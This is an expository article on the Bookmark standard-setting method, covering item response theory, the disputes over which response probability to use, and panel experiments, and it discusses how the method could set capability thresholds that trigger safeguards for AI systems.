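# The Bookmark standard-setting method and its use for AI capability thresholds

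## How the Bookmark procedure turns judgments into a cut score

The Bookmark method is a way to decide what test score should count as good enough. Judges read the test's questions from easiest to hardest, and each judge marks the place where a test taker who only just meets the standard would no longer be likely to succeed. A statistical model converts that place into a score. Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced the method in 1996, and it soon became common in US school testing.

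Companies that build AI systems and the governments that regulate them face a similar problem. Some have named capabilities that require extra safeguards, and somebody has to decide which test results show that a system has reached them. Whether experts could set trustworthy thresholds by marking a place in an ordered set of AI tasks depends on how the Bookmark method works, how it has fared with human test takers, and whether results from AI systems fit its statistical model.

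A cut score is a point on a test's scale that separates one category, such as "pass", from the next. Standard setting is a structured procedure in which judges, known as panelists, recommend a cut score. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) point out in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards* that a school board or licensing agency usually has the authority to adopt, adjust or reject the recommendation. Panelists turn a policy, usually a few sentences about what a "proficient" person can do, into a point on the scale, rather than finding a boundary that already existed. Zieky and Perie say in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that there is no true cut score that even ideal judges with an ideal method could find.

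Panelists make their judgments about a borderline examinee, an imagined test taker who only just meets the standard. They don't use the average proficient student because the cut score has to separate the weakest test taker who should pass from the strongest who should not.

### What the method replaced

The usual procedure before 1996 was the Angoff method, named for Angoff's 1971 chapter on test scores. For each test item, an Angoff panelist estimates the proportion of borderline examinees who would answer it correctly. The sum of these estimates is that panelist's cut score. On a 50-item test with three cut scores, each panelist has to estimate 150 proportions.

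Lin (2006), in *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards*, reports complaints that the Angoff method is tedious and poorly suited to essays and other questions with several score points. Bejar found in 1983 that judges tend to overestimate performance on hard items and underestimate it on easy ones. Shepard, Glaser and Bohrnstedt argued in 1993 that the mental task is close to impossible. The errors can be large. MacCann and Stanley (2006), in *The Use of Rasch Modeling To Improve Standard Setting*, examined a panel of experienced teachers' Angoff ratings for a mathematics test in New South Wales. On one item, the panel expected 90 percent of borderline top-band students to succeed, but a model fitted to the students' answers predicted 55 percent.

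Lewis, Mitzel and Green used real test takers' answers, rather than judges' estimates, to order the items by difficulty. Each panelist places one bookmark for each cut score. Cizek and colleagues liken the task to a classical psychophysics experiment, in which a stimulus changes in small steps and the subject reports the first step that makes a noticeable difference.

How much this reduces the mental load is debatable. A Bookmark panelist still has to imagine a borderline examinee and keep a probability in mind while reading. But Schulz and Mitzel argue in *The Mapmark Standard Setting Method* that panelists don't need to make an estimate for every item and can concentrate on the part of the test where the borderline plausibly lies. Cizek and colleagues were more cautious in 2004, and left it to future research to determine whether people apply a fixed probability more consistently than they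 produce Angoff estimates.

### Item response theory

The ordering rests on item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the probability of success on an item from the test taker's ability and the item's properties. The simplest is the one-parameter or Rasch model. Ability, written θ, and difficulty, written b, lie on the same scale, and only the distance between them matters:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

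A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Ability and difficulty are measured in logits (log odds), so one more logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Most estimates fall between −4 and +4.

The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which says how sharply success rises around the difficulty:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Someone whose ability is half a logit above an item's difficulty has a 73 percent chance of success if the item's discrimination, a, is 2, but only a 56 percent chance if a is 0.5. The item with high discrimination separates people just above its difficulty from people just below it, while the other hardly does.

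The three-parameter model allows for guessing. On a multiple-choice item even a very weak test taker has some chance, c, of hitting the right option:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Many authors, including Cizek and colleagues, write 1.7a where these formulas have a. The constant changes the units of discrimination but not the shape of the curve.

All three models assume that a single ability explains performance on all the items, an assumption known as unidimensionality. In calibration, statisticians estimate the item properties from the responses of many test takers. For the New South Wales test, MacCann and Stanley drew a random sample of 10,000 from the roughly 78,000 students who sat it.

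The example from here on uses five invented items that follow the Rasch model, with difficulties of −1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.6. A person of ability 0 has success probabilities of about 77, 60, 48, 29 and 17 percent on them. These probabilities fall gradually and don't show where "can do" becomes "cannot", so somebody has to choose that point.

### Response probability and the location of an item

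The response probability (RP) is the chance of success that counts as being able to do an item. RP50, RP67 and RP80 stand for 50, 67 and 80 percent. The developers of the method chose 67 percent, or two chances in three, and the choice has been in dispute ever since. Once an organisation has fixed the RP, each item has an RP location: the ability at which a test taker has exactly that chance of success. For the two-parameter model, solving for θ gives

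θ_RP = b + ln(RP / (1 − RP)) / a

At RP50 the logarithm is zero, so an item's location equals its difficulty. Under the Rasch model, where a is 1, RP67 adds 0.708 logits to every difficulty. (Some papers use exactly two thirds, which adds 0.693.) With the 0.708 shift, the five items have RP67 locations of −0.49, 0.31, 0.81, 1.61 and 2.31.

Accounting for guessing with the three-parameter formula would change the logarithm to ln((RP − c) / (1 − RP)), where c is the chance of guessing correctly. An item with a 25 percent chance of a correct guess and a discrimination of 1 would then be only 0.24 logits above its difficulty. The developers set c to zero when they compute locations. They reason that panelists are judging what an examinee should know, which doesn't include luck.

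The Rasch model adds the same amount to every item's difficulty to get its location, so ordering items by location or by difficulty gives the same result. The two orders can differ when items vary in discrimination. Suppose one item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, and another has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 1.5. The first is easier at RP50, but at RP67 its location is 1.42 and the second item's is 0.97, so their order reverses.

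Accounts of the method differ on how to order the items. MacCann and Stanley sort by location, while Cizek and colleagues say to sort by difficulty whichever model is used. Sorting by location prevents a problem that occurs in Cizek and colleagues' own worked example, from a British reading test for 11-year-olds, where a later bookmark can give a lower cut score. The item on page 5 has an RP67 location of −1.492 and the item on page 6 has a location of −1.517, so a panelist who moved the bookmark one page later to demand more would have lowered the cut score.

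### A session from calibration to scale score

Before panelists arrive, statisticians calibrate the items and print the ordered item booklet, with one item per page. Cizek and colleagues reproduce a page from the booklet for a high-school reading test. It shows item 22 of the original test, now on page 35, with the correct answer marked and a note that an examinee needs an ability of 1.725 for a 67 percent chance of answering correctly. An item map goes with the booklet. The fullest version places the items along a number line, so panelists can see how much neighbouring items differ in difficulty. Often the map is just a table that lists each item's content, location and original position, with room for the panelist's notes on what the item measures and why it is harder than the one before.

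Questions that allow partial credit appear more than once. A question worth three points takes up three pages, one for each score above zero, and each page carries a sample answer that earned that score. The location of a score point is the ability at which an examinee has the chosen RP of earning that score or a higher one. To find it, the statistician needs a model for every possible score. In the partial-credit version of the Rasch model, the probability of scoring x is proportional to

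exp((θ − δ₁) + (θ − δ₂) + … + (θ − δₓ))

where each δ is the difficulty of one further step, and a score of zero has weight 1. In the British reading test one three-point question turns up on pages 29, 40 and 47, at locations of 0.12, 1.92 and 4.16. Earning something on it was moderately hard, and full marks were out of reach for nearly everyone.

Lin gives a minimum of 18 panelists for each grade and subject, divided into tables of five to seven. The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) describes in detail a session held in July 2004, when a US expert committee had to set performance levels for a national survey of adult literacy. The session had 42 panelists, most of them adult educators, at nine tables. Richard Patz, one of the method's developers, trained them. They answered the survey's questions themselves, discussed what each item demanded, and then opened their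 booklets, which held 39 items for prose, 71 for documents and 42 for quantitative tasks.

Panelists also receive performance-level descriptions, short texts that say what a person at each level can do. The panel has no other statement of the standard, so a vague description leaves panelists with a vague idea of the borderline examinee. Sources differ on when to write the descriptions. Zieky and Perie want them finished before anyone sets a cut score. In Lin's account, panelists produce the final descriptions during the session by summarising the content of the items that precede the bookmark. The literacy committee handed out drafts at the start and asked panelists to edit them at the end. A description written after the bookmark is placed will match the test well, but it can't serve as an independent check on the placement.

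Then each panelist works alone. Starting at page 1, the panelist considers whether a person with the described skills would have a 67 percent chance of answering the item correctly. The panelist turns the page if the answer is yes, and places the bookmark on the first item for which it is no. Zieky and Perie advise panelists to read past that point to check that they would also say no to the items that follow. To set a second, higher cut score, the panelist continues from the first bookmark, using the next description.

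In the five-item example, a panelist judges that the borderline examinee has at least a 67 percent chance of answering each of items 1, 2 and 3 correctly, but a lower chance on item 4. The panelist therefore places the bookmark on item 4.

There are normally three rounds. After the first, the panelists at each table compare placements. In Lin's description, each panelist marks everyone else's choices in the booklet, and the discussion centres on the items between the earliest and latest markers. The literacy panelists had nearly two hours for this. Panelists then place their bookmarks again, alone. Before the third round, they usually see impact data, the percentage of real test takers who would fall in each category if the current medians stood. Agreement is welcome but not required. Because the tables are kept apart through the first two rounds, the spread of their medians also shows how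 far another panel might have differed.

The panel's recommendation is normally the median of the third-round placements, but Cizek and colleagues use the mean in their worked example. Of the twelve panelists in the example, seven marked page 6, three marked page 5 and two marked page 2 or earlier. The median location is −1.517 logits. The mean of the twelve listed locations is −1.65 (the module prints −1.594), so the two early bookmarks pull the mean more than a tenth of a logit below the median.

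The last step converts the cut from logits to the units used for reporting. Logits are negative for half the population, so testing agencies rescale them, often to a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. For the prose part of the literacy survey, the National Research Council multiplied θ by about 54.97 and added 284.81. An agency that prefers raw marks can add up the probabilities that a person at the cut succeeds on each item in the test. In the British example, the cut came out at about 15 marks out of 50, even though no panelist went past page 6. A person with a 67 percent chance on the item on page 6 also has some chance on the 44 pages after it, and those chances add to the total.

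### Which item supplies the cut score

The panelist has said yes to item 3 and no to item 4, but the cut score has to be a single number, and these answers don't determine which one. Two conventions are used to choose it.

Lin sets the cut score at the location of the item just before the bookmark, which is the last item the borderline examinee can do. Others use the location of the marked item itself. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* reports that Korea used the marked item's scale score as the initial cut when it first applied the method in 2002, to set a basic standard for third-year elementary pupils. Cizek and colleagues do the same in their worked example.

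With the bookmark on item 4, Lin's convention puts the cut at 0.81 and the other convention puts it at 1.61. If abilities in the population have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, these cuts correspond to scores of 581 and 661 on a scale with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. People exactly at the two cuts would perform as follows.

| Item | Difficulty b | RP67 location | Success at ability 0.81 | Success at ability 1.61 |
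|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −0.49 | 88% | 94% |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.31 | 77% | 88% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 67% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.61 | 48% | 67% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.31 | 31% | 50% |
| Expected raw score | | | 3.1 of 5 | 3.8 of 5 |

Taken literally, the panelist's judgment places the borderline examinee at 0.81 or above and below 1.61, but does not determine where in that interval. Lin's convention sets the cut score at 0.81, while the other sets it at 1.61, where the borderline examinee would have the 67 percent chance on item 4 that the panelist has just denied. Lin's convention is therefore more consistent with the judgment, though it sets the cut score too low whenever the borderline examinee's ability is above 0.81.

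The gap is usually narrower in a real test, because there are more items. In MacCann and Stanley's sample booklet, a judge has set the bookmark between two mathematics items with locations of 1.83 and 2.25, which correspond to cuts of 40.4 and 42.8 marks out of 50. The choice between these cuts still makes a difference of 2.4 marks, and it depends on a clerical rule rather than any panelist's opinion. The gap is largest in tests with few items near the cut.

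### The counterpart for AI systems

A capability trigger is a level of AI capability that a developer or regulator has said must lead to some safeguard or decision. For instance, a company might commit to tighter security once a model can carry out most of a network intrusion unaided. Like a performance-level description, a trigger usually describes in a sentence or two what the system can do, without giving a number. The Bookmark method turns such descriptions into numbers, and each of its parts has a plausible counterpart in the AI setting.

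| In a test of people | For AI systems |
|---|---|
| Item | A task with a scored outcome |
| Examinee | A model, together with the tools and instructions it runs with |
| Calibration | Estimating task properties from the results of many models |
| Ordered item booklet | The tasks in order of RP location |
| Performance-level description | The wording of the trigger |
| Borderline examinee | An imagined model that only just reaches the trigger |
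| Panelist | An expert in the field concerned, such as computer security |
| Impact data | The existing models that would fall above the proposed cut |
| Body that adopts the cut score | The developer or the regulator |

Some of these pairs match more closely than others. Teachers have met hundreds of students near the borderline, and Zieky and Perie expect judges in schools to know what students learn. No security expert knows models that only just reach a trigger that well, particularly if none exists yet. Calibration is also harder, because there are far fewer distinct models than students in a state, and many models are closely related.

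The response probability may be easier to interpret for AI models than for human examinees. Panelists get inconsistent explanations of what 67 percent means. It can mean that two thirds of a group of borderline examinees would succeed, or that one such examinee would succeed two times out of three. An evaluator can estimate the second probability directly by running a model on the same task thirty times, which testers don't do with pupils.

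The consequences of error also differ from those in most classrooms. Raising a cut score reduces the number of people who pass when they should fail, but increases the number who fail when they should pass. Zieky and Perie use airline pilot licensing as an example where wrongly passing someone is clearly worse. With a capability threshold, the dangerous mistake is to place a model below the cut when it belongs above, which is a reason to set the cut low when the evidence is unclear.

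Suppose the five items were AI tasks, a panel of experts had put its bookmark on task 4, and a new model had an ability of 1.2. The model would succeed on task 3 about 75 percent of the time and on task 4 about 57 percent. The safeguards would apply to it if the cut were 0.81 but not if the cut were 1.61, even though the experts' judgment would be the same in both cases.

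## Mathematical arguments about the response probability

The examples so far have used a response probability of 67 percent, but item response theory does not single out that number. RP50 and RP80 have also been used, and each of the three values reflects a different idea of what it means to be able to do a task.

### Where the three values come from

RP50 comes from the Rasch model, where it is the midpoint and steepest point of the curve. Anyone who locates items at their difficulty is using RP50. But RP50 is hard to explain. Kolstad (2018), in *The Basis of Scale Anchoring in Item Mapping*, quotes the psychometrician Robert Mislevy on a paradox: a person's answer tells us most about their ability at the point where knowing their ability helps least in predicting the answer. Readers of test reports also find it odd to call someone proficient at a task that the person fails half the time.

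RP80 began as a reply to that complaint. In 1982 Bock, Mislevy and Woodson proposed calling the 80 percent point an item's "mastery threshold". Albert Beaton then used 80 percent to describe results from the 1984 reading test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of what schoolchildren know. A 1985 survey of young adults' literacy and the National Adult Literacy Survey of 1992 took the figure from NAEP.

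NAEP soon stopped using RP80. On its 1986 mathematics test, too few items reached the top level at 80 percent, so the staff used 65, the midpoint between 80 and 50. NAEP's governing board later found that even 65 percent left few items to illustrate its "Advanced" level, and lowered the criterion to 50. Both changes were made to give the reports enough examples to print, not because of a theory of mastery.

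The Bookmark developers' response probability of 67 percent, or two times out of three, is close to NAEP's compromise. According to Kolstad, state testing programmes often settled on a two-thirds probability because it is easy to explain to panelists.

### The complaint about the adult literacy survey

The first report of the 1992 survey placed 47 percent of American adults in the lowest two of five levels of prose literacy and described them as at risk. Yet most people in those levels said they read and wrote English "well" or "very well". Sticht and Armstrong suggested in 1994 that the 80 percent rule might explain part of the gap.

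In *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention* (2001), Kolstad worked out how large that part could be. He kept the kinds of task in each level as constant as he could and recalculated the boundaries for other response probabilities. The survey reported scores from 0 to 500, and each middle level was 50 points wide.

| | RP80 | RP65 | RP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary between Levels 1 and 2 | 225 | 202 | 183 |
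| Adults in Level 1 | 20% | 13% | 9% |
| Adults in Level 2 | 27% | 19% | 13% |
| Adults in Level 3 | 32% | 30% | 24% |
| Adults in Level 4 | 18% | 26% | 30% |
| Adults in Level 5 | 3% | 12% | 24% |

Changing from RP80 to RP50 moves a quarter of the adult population, about 48 million people, out of the lowest two levels without changing anyone's score. The lowest boundary moves by 42 points, while the standard error of the national average was 0.7 points.

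Under RP80, the descriptions attached to the scores understated literacy, though the scores themselves did not. The first report did not state the response probability behind its map of tasks, and readers took "below the level of this task" to mean "unable to do it". In 1993, the *New York Times* reported that about half of those tested could not answer a question harder than the samples it printed. One sample was a prose task about an appliance repair. According to Kolstad's 2018 paper, 52 percent of adults reached the top of that task's level, but 72 percent answered the task correctly. In a similar case from the National Research Council, writing a letter about a credit card error counted as a Level 3 task under RP80, although 55 percent of people in Level 2 would be expected to do it correctly.

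Kolstad points out a further weakness in the mastery argument, which is that it supports an RP well above 50 percent but fits 70, 75 or 85 as well as it fits 80. The same reasoning calls for a low RP, such as 20 percent, when an analyst wants to be confident that people *cannot* do a task. At RP20 only 5 percent of adults fall in Level 1, close to the 4 percent who answered no prose task correctly. A low RP matters for a capability trigger because a developer can hardly describe a model as unable to carry out an attack that it completes one time in five.

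Kolstad prefers RP50 for two reasons. The first is that it minimizes wrong predictions when an analyst predicts that everyone above an item's location will succeed on it and everyone below will fail. Under RP50, each person gets the more probable prediction. A higher RP reduces the number of people who are predicted to succeed but fail, and increases the number who are predicted to fail but succeed by a larger amount. For example, one literacy task had an RP80 location of 317. Nearly half of all adults answered it correctly, but only a quarter scored above 317, so nearly half of those who answered correctly would be classified as lacking the skill.

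He also argues that a 50 percent chance on one item doesn't mean half-mastery of the subject, because a test taker's score depends on all the answers together. If two people have the same score and only one of them misses an item located at that score, that person must have made up for it elsewhere, typically on a harder item. Kolstad illustrates this with 29 literacy items and a score of about 243. He swaps right and wrong answers until all the easy items are right and all the hard ones are wrong, and the score hardly changes. In patterns like this from the 1992 survey, the hardest item answered correctly had an average success probability of 51 percent.

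Both reasons are good for reporting survey results but weaker in a Bookmark session, where the panelist decides what a borderline examinee should be able to do rather than predicting an answer.

### Huynh's derivation of two thirds

Huynh (1998) gave a mathematical argument for RP67 in *On Score Locations of Binary and Partial Credit Items*, which proposed placing each response at the ability where it contributes most information. He had drafted the paper for NAEP's technical committee, and NAEP had by then already used 65 percent for years.

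Item information measures how much an answer to an item narrows the estimate of a test taker's ability. The variance of that estimate is roughly 1 divided by the total information from all the items. For the two-parameter model the information is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the probability of success at ability θ. It peaks at P = 1/2, which would favour RP50. Huynh's step was to divide the information between the two possible responses in proportion to how often each occurs:

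I(θ) = P × I(θ) + (1 − P) × I(θ)

The first term is the part credited to a correct response. Written out, it is

a²P²(1 − P)

The information credited to a correct response is a²P²(1 − P). Its derivative with respect to P is a²P(2 − 3P), which is zero at P = 2/3. The probability of success always rises with ability, so this information is largest at the ability that gives a two-thirds chance of success. The information credited to an incorrect response, a²P(1 − P)², peaks at P = 1/3.

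Guessing raises the figure. In the three-parameter model the information is

I(θ) = a²(P − c)²(1 − P) / ((1 − c)²P)

and multiplying by P cancels the P underneath, leaving (P − c)²(1 − P) times a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − P) = P − c, so

P = (2 + c) / 3

For a four-option multiple-choice item with c = 0.25, the peak is at 75 percent.

The values for an item with discrimination 1 and no guessing show how much depends on the division.

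| Chance of success | Item information | Credited to a correct response | Credited to an incorrect response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 66.7% | 0.222 | 0.148 | 0.074 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.032 |

Huynh's criterion peaks at two thirds, but the peak is fairly flat. RP50 keeps 84 percent of the maximum and RP80 keeps 86 percent, so a programme using RP80 would lose little by this measure.

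### Baldwin's objections

Baldwin criticized the use of this result in *Some Problems With the Analytical Argument in Support of RP67* (2018–19). Defenders of the Bookmark method had often justified giving judges the 67 percent figure by saying that it maximizes the information for a correct response. Baldwin argued that the formula is incorrect, that a correct response, an incorrect response and the item as a whole all carry the same information, and that the approach uses the wrong likelihood function.

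The claim of equal information is easy to check. A likelihood function gives the probability of the observed answers for each possible ability, and information is the curvature of its logarithm. A sharply curved function pins the ability down, while a flat one leaves it vague. For one item in the two-parameter model:

| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | ln P | ln(1 − P) |
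| Slope | a(1 − P) | −aP |
| Curvature (with sign reversed) | a²P(1 − P) | a²P(1 − P) |

The slopes differ, since a correct answer pushes the estimate up and an incorrect one pushes it down, but the curvatures are identical. This also follows from the more general formula in *Test and item information functions in dexter* (2018), the documentation of a software package for analysing tests. In that formula, the answer enters the slope only through a term that doesn't depend on ability, so differentiating again removes that term. With the Rasch model's a = 1, the curvature is P(1 − P), which *Item Response Thresholds Models* also gives as the item's information.

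If "the information in a correct response" means what the analyst learns once a correct response has occurred, Baldwin is right and the peak is at 50 percent. Huynh's quantity is the share of the expected information that comes from correct responses, weighted by how often they happen. His algebra for that share is sound, so "incorrect" is too strong a word for it, but it is a mistake to treat the share as the information itself. Correct responses contribute more at 67 percent than at 50 percent partly because they are more frequent.

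The equality holds only when there is no guessing. With a guessing parameter c of 0.25, the curvature for an observed correct answer peaks where the chance of success is about 75 percent, which happens to match Huynh's formula. With c = 0.1 it peaks at about 64.5 percent, whereas Huynh's formula gives 70 percent, and as c shrinks to zero the peak falls to 50 percent. This doesn't justify RP67, because the Bookmark developers set c to zero when they compute locations.

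The most serious objection concerns the likelihood. Item information measures how much a test taker's answer helps in estimating that test taker's ability. In a Bookmark session, however, the data are the panelists' bookmarks, and the unknown is the ability that the panelists have in mind for the borderline examinee. Finding the RP that gives the most precise estimate of that ability would require a model of the panelists' mistakes.

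Neither of two simple models of panelists' errors favours Huynh's value of two thirds. Suppose first that panelists misjudge every probability by about 10 percentage points. An error of that size in P shifts the implied ability by roughly 0.10 / (aP(1 − P)). With a = 1, the shift is 0.40 logits at RP50, 0.45 at RP67 and 0.63 at RP80, so RP50 gives the smallest error. If panelists' errors instead have a constant size in logits, the precision is the same for every RP. Some other pattern of error might favour two thirds, for instance if people understand "two times out of three" much better than "half the time", but that would be a finding about people and couldn't be derived from the item response curve.

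Baldwin's objections therefore succeed against the claim that RP67 is mathematically the best instruction for judges, but they don't show that it is a bad instruction or support a different number.

### A judge who knew the true probabilities

A more basic reason why no RP should be optimal is that the choice of RP would make no difference for a judge who applied the rule perfectly.

Suppose a judge pictures a borderline examinee of ability θ* and knows that examinee's chance of success on every item. The judge says yes to each item where the chance is at least RP, and the items follow the Rasch model. The hardest item that still gets a yes has difficulty

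b = θ* − ln(RP / (1 − RP))

To turn the bookmark into a cut score, the statistician adds ln(RP / (1 − RP)) back. The two terms cancel, so the cut score is θ*. With a higher RP, the judge stops at an easier item and the statistician adds a correspondingly larger amount. The two-parameter model gives the same result for each item, with both terms divided by a.

The five items in the previous section's booklet have difficulties of −1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.6. A borderline examinee of ability 1.0 has a 90, 80, 71, 52 and 35 percent chance, respectively, of answering them correctly. The table compares a judge who moves the bookmark to suit the RP with one who leaves it on item 4 whatever the RP is. Both cuts follow Lin's convention, which puts the cut at the last item before the bookmark. The last row is based on the assumption that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

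| | RP50 | RP67 | RP80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting judge's bookmark | item 5 | item 4 | item 3 |
| Resulting cut score | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Cut score with bookmark fixed on item 4 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 1.49 |
| Population above the fixed-bookmark cut | 46% | 21% | 7% |

The adjusting judge's cut scores all lie just below 1.0. They differ only because the booklet has gaps in difficulty between its items. If it had an item at every difficulty, they would all be exactly 1.0. The other judge's cut score rises by 1.39 logits from RP50 to RP80, which lowers the share of people who pass from nearly half to one in fourteen.

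Kolstad's literacy figures belong to the second case. He changed the RP but kept the grouping of tasks fixed, with no panel to regroup them. As the National Research Council notes, his calculation depends on the everyday meaning of "likely to get it right" staying the same when the number changes. The calculation shows how much the RP matters if judges don't adjust to it, but it isn't evidence that they fail to adjust. That has to be tested by experiment. Baldwin interprets the experimental results as a sign that panelists aren't doing the task they were given.

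### Discrimination and the order of the booklet

As the previous section noted, changing the RP can also reorder the booklet when items differ in discrimination. The swap happens at the RP where the items' curves cross. Take two items:

| | Discrimination a | Difficulty b | RP50 location | RP67 location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Item B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.21 |

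These two curves cross at an ability of 0.66, where the chance of success on either item is 58 percent. Raising the RP past 58 percent therefore changes the order from B first to A first.

Reversals in real tests can be much larger. The National Research Council lists the properties of 44 prose tasks from a 1990 literacy survey of job-seekers. One task, on a text about capital gains, had by far the lowest discrimination of the set. When the tasks are ranked using those properties, it is the 17th easiest at RP50, the 35th at RP67 and the 41st at RP80. A panelist would find it before the middle of the RP50 booklet and near the end of the RP80 booklet.

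The perfect judge can still place the bookmark correctly if the statisticians order the booklet by item locations at the chosen RP. Every item located at or below θ* then comes before every item located above it, so the judge's answers change from yes to no at a single place. If the statisticians sort the booklet by difficulty but tell judges to use 67 percent, there may be no such place. For example, a borderline examinee of ability 1.0 has a 64 percent chance on item B and a 73 percent chance on item A. Sorting by difficulty puts B before A, so the judge says no to B and then yes to A. Cizek and colleagues' advice to sort by difficulty is therefore safe only when all discriminations are equal, as in the Rasch model.

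Ordinary judges have a harder time, because they can't tell from reading an item how sharply success on it rises with ability. They can see that the capital gains text is dense, but not that good readers miss the item surprisingly often and poor readers sometimes get it right. Kolstad objects that a high RP sets the strictest standard for the items that provide the least information about ability. In his illustration, the gap between two items grows from 30 points at RP50 to 53 points at RP65 only because one of them discriminates less well.

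RP50 avoids this problem because an item's RP50 location doesn't depend on its discrimination. It also gives the most precise locations. For the credit card letter, the National Research Council puts the statistical uncertainty at 3 points on the literacy scale for RP50, 4 for RP67 and 5 for RP80. These differences are small compared with the effect of changing the RP, which moves the task's location from 246 at RP50 to 264 at RP67 and 280 at RP80.

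### The correction for guessing

The Bookmark developers' decision to leave luck out of multiple-choice locations rests on a simple model. Each test taker either knows the answer, with probability k, or guesses, with a chance c of being right:

P = k + (1 − k)c

Solving for the chance of knowing gives

k = (P − c) / (1 − c)

In the three-parameter model, k follows the two-parameter curve, so when the developers set c to zero, they place the item where a test taker has a 67 percent chance of *knowing* the answer. On a four-option item, that person's chance of *giving* the right answer is 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.25, or about 75 percent.

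In 1995, NAEP adopted nearly the same values, 65 percent for questions with written answers and 74 percent for multiple choice. A test-taker who has a 65 percent chance of knowing the answer, and otherwise a one in four chance of guessing it, will answer correctly 73.75 percent of the time. Removing the effect of guessing from Huynh's formula, (2 + c)/3, where c is the chance of guessing correctly, always leaves exactly two thirds. The correction for guessing and Huynh's derivation are therefore consistent, but that doesn't make either a good guide for judges.

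Baldwin and others have criticized the correction. It is right only if test takers either know the answer or guess blindly, and many do neither. Someone who can rule out two of four options has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and that partial knowledge is part of what the test should measure. The parameter c is the floor of the curve, the success rate that the weakest test takers approach, and it can have causes other than guessing. *The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory* (de Ayala, 2022) describes a similar floor in a true/false questionnaire on neuroticism, which has no correct answers to guess. Inattention or fatigue leads some people to give an answer that doesn't fit them.

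The correction also depends on panelists excluding lucky guesses exactly as the formula does. Suppose a panelist, asked for a 67 percent chance of a correct answer, includes lucky guesses in that chance. For a four-option item with discrimination 1, that judgment corresponds to an ability 0.24 logits above the item's difficulty, but the correction places the item 0.71 logits above it. The cut score is then 0.47 logits too high, or 47 points on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 100. Trainers can tell panelists to ignore luck, but the chance of knowing an answer is harder to picture than the chance of answering correctly, and students' results don't show it directly.

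In a booklet that mixes formats, a multiple-choice item and a written item with equal difficulty and discrimination share a location after the correction for guessing. Without the correction, the multiple-choice item would be 0.47 logits lower and come earlier in the booklet. A panelist who knows from experience that students do better on multiple-choice questions may therefore think the printed order is wrong, although the statisticians deliberately removed the effect of guessing from it.

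### Response probability as a convention

Defenders of the method can reply, without relying on Huynh's derivation, that the RP defines "can do" for judges. It has to be clear and every judge has to use the same one, but it doesn't have to be optimal, any more than a unit of length does.

The National Research Council accepted that purely statistical considerations point to RP50. But it cited reports by Williams and Schulz that judges find a 50–50 chance very hard to use, and it thought that most readers want to know about something like mastery. A two-in-three chance is easy to read as "more likely than not". The Council recommended RP67 as a compromise, noting that such values are arbitrary. The international Survey of Adult Skills also uses RP67, whereas earlier adult literacy surveys used RP80. The OECD explains in *Relationship between the level of descriptors* that this change affects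 how proficiency is described but does not change the estimates of proficiency.

This defence is better than the one from information, and Baldwin's algebra doesn't undermine it. People convert feet to metres exactly, so changing units is harmless, but changing the RP is harmless only if judges move their bookmarks as far as the arithmetic requires. Between RP50 and RP80 that distance is 1.39 logits in the Rasch model, and judges have to estimate it by intuition. A judge who takes both numbers to mean "probably" will put the bookmark in the same place each time.

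The National Research Council suggests a high RP where the stakes are high, as in licensing, so that those who pass have surely mastered the material. This makes sense for reporting which tasks people can do, but in a Bookmark session a high RP makes the standard stricter only if the judges fail to compensate for it. Judges who did compensate would set the same cut score under RP50 and RP80, so an agency that wanted a stricter licensing standard would have to describe a more capable borderline candidate.

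## Experiments that changed the instructions or the booklet

When the response probability (RP) changes, a perfect judge moves the bookmark so that the cut score stays the same. To test whether real panelists do this, researchers keep the standard fixed and change one feature of the procedure for some panelists, such as giving them a different RP or a booklet of harder items. They then compare the cut scores. If all the panelists have the same borderline examinee in mind, their cut scores should agree, apart from chance and the gaps between items.

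A test like this doesn't need a true cut score for comparison. Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues (2017) point out in *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments* that outside evidence for a performance standard is hard to collect, so the case for a standard relies heavily on whether the experts' judgments are consistent with one another. They were surprised that so little evidence of this kind existed for such a widely used method.

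### The adult literacy session of 2004

The National Research Council's July 2004 session has the fullest published record of these experiments. Its committee faced an existing dispute over the 80 percent rule in the 1992 literacy survey, and used its panel to test how much the RP matters. Staff grouped the 42 panelists by their jobs and the kinds of adults they worked with, then randomly assigned the members of each group to nine tables. Three tables used RP50, three used RP67 and three used RP80, each with a booklet ordered at its own RP. Each table covered two of the three literacy areas, so the final results for each area and RP come from two tables with eight to ten panelists in total.

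The three sets of instructions differed only in the RP. They said that the least literate adult who meets the standard would correctly answer the items just before the bookmark with a probability at or just above the RP, and the items just after it with a probability just below the RP. According to the session's agenda, each group had ten minutes of separate training on its RP. The organisers asked panelists not to discuss their instructions with other tables.

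The committee wanted three cut scores, for Basic, Intermediate and Advanced literacy. Each cell below gives the median bookmark in the final round, the median cut score and the percentage of adults who scored below that cut score.

| Cut score | RP50 | RP67 | RP80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prose | item 8; 205.5; 14.1% | item 6; 211; 15.5% | item 6; 226; 20.6% |
| Intermediate prose | item 23.5; 277; 48.2% | item 20; 270; 43.6% | item 20; 289; 56.2% |
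| Advanced prose | item 36.5; 351.5; 90.9% | item 33; 336; 84.5% | item 32; 362; 93.9% |
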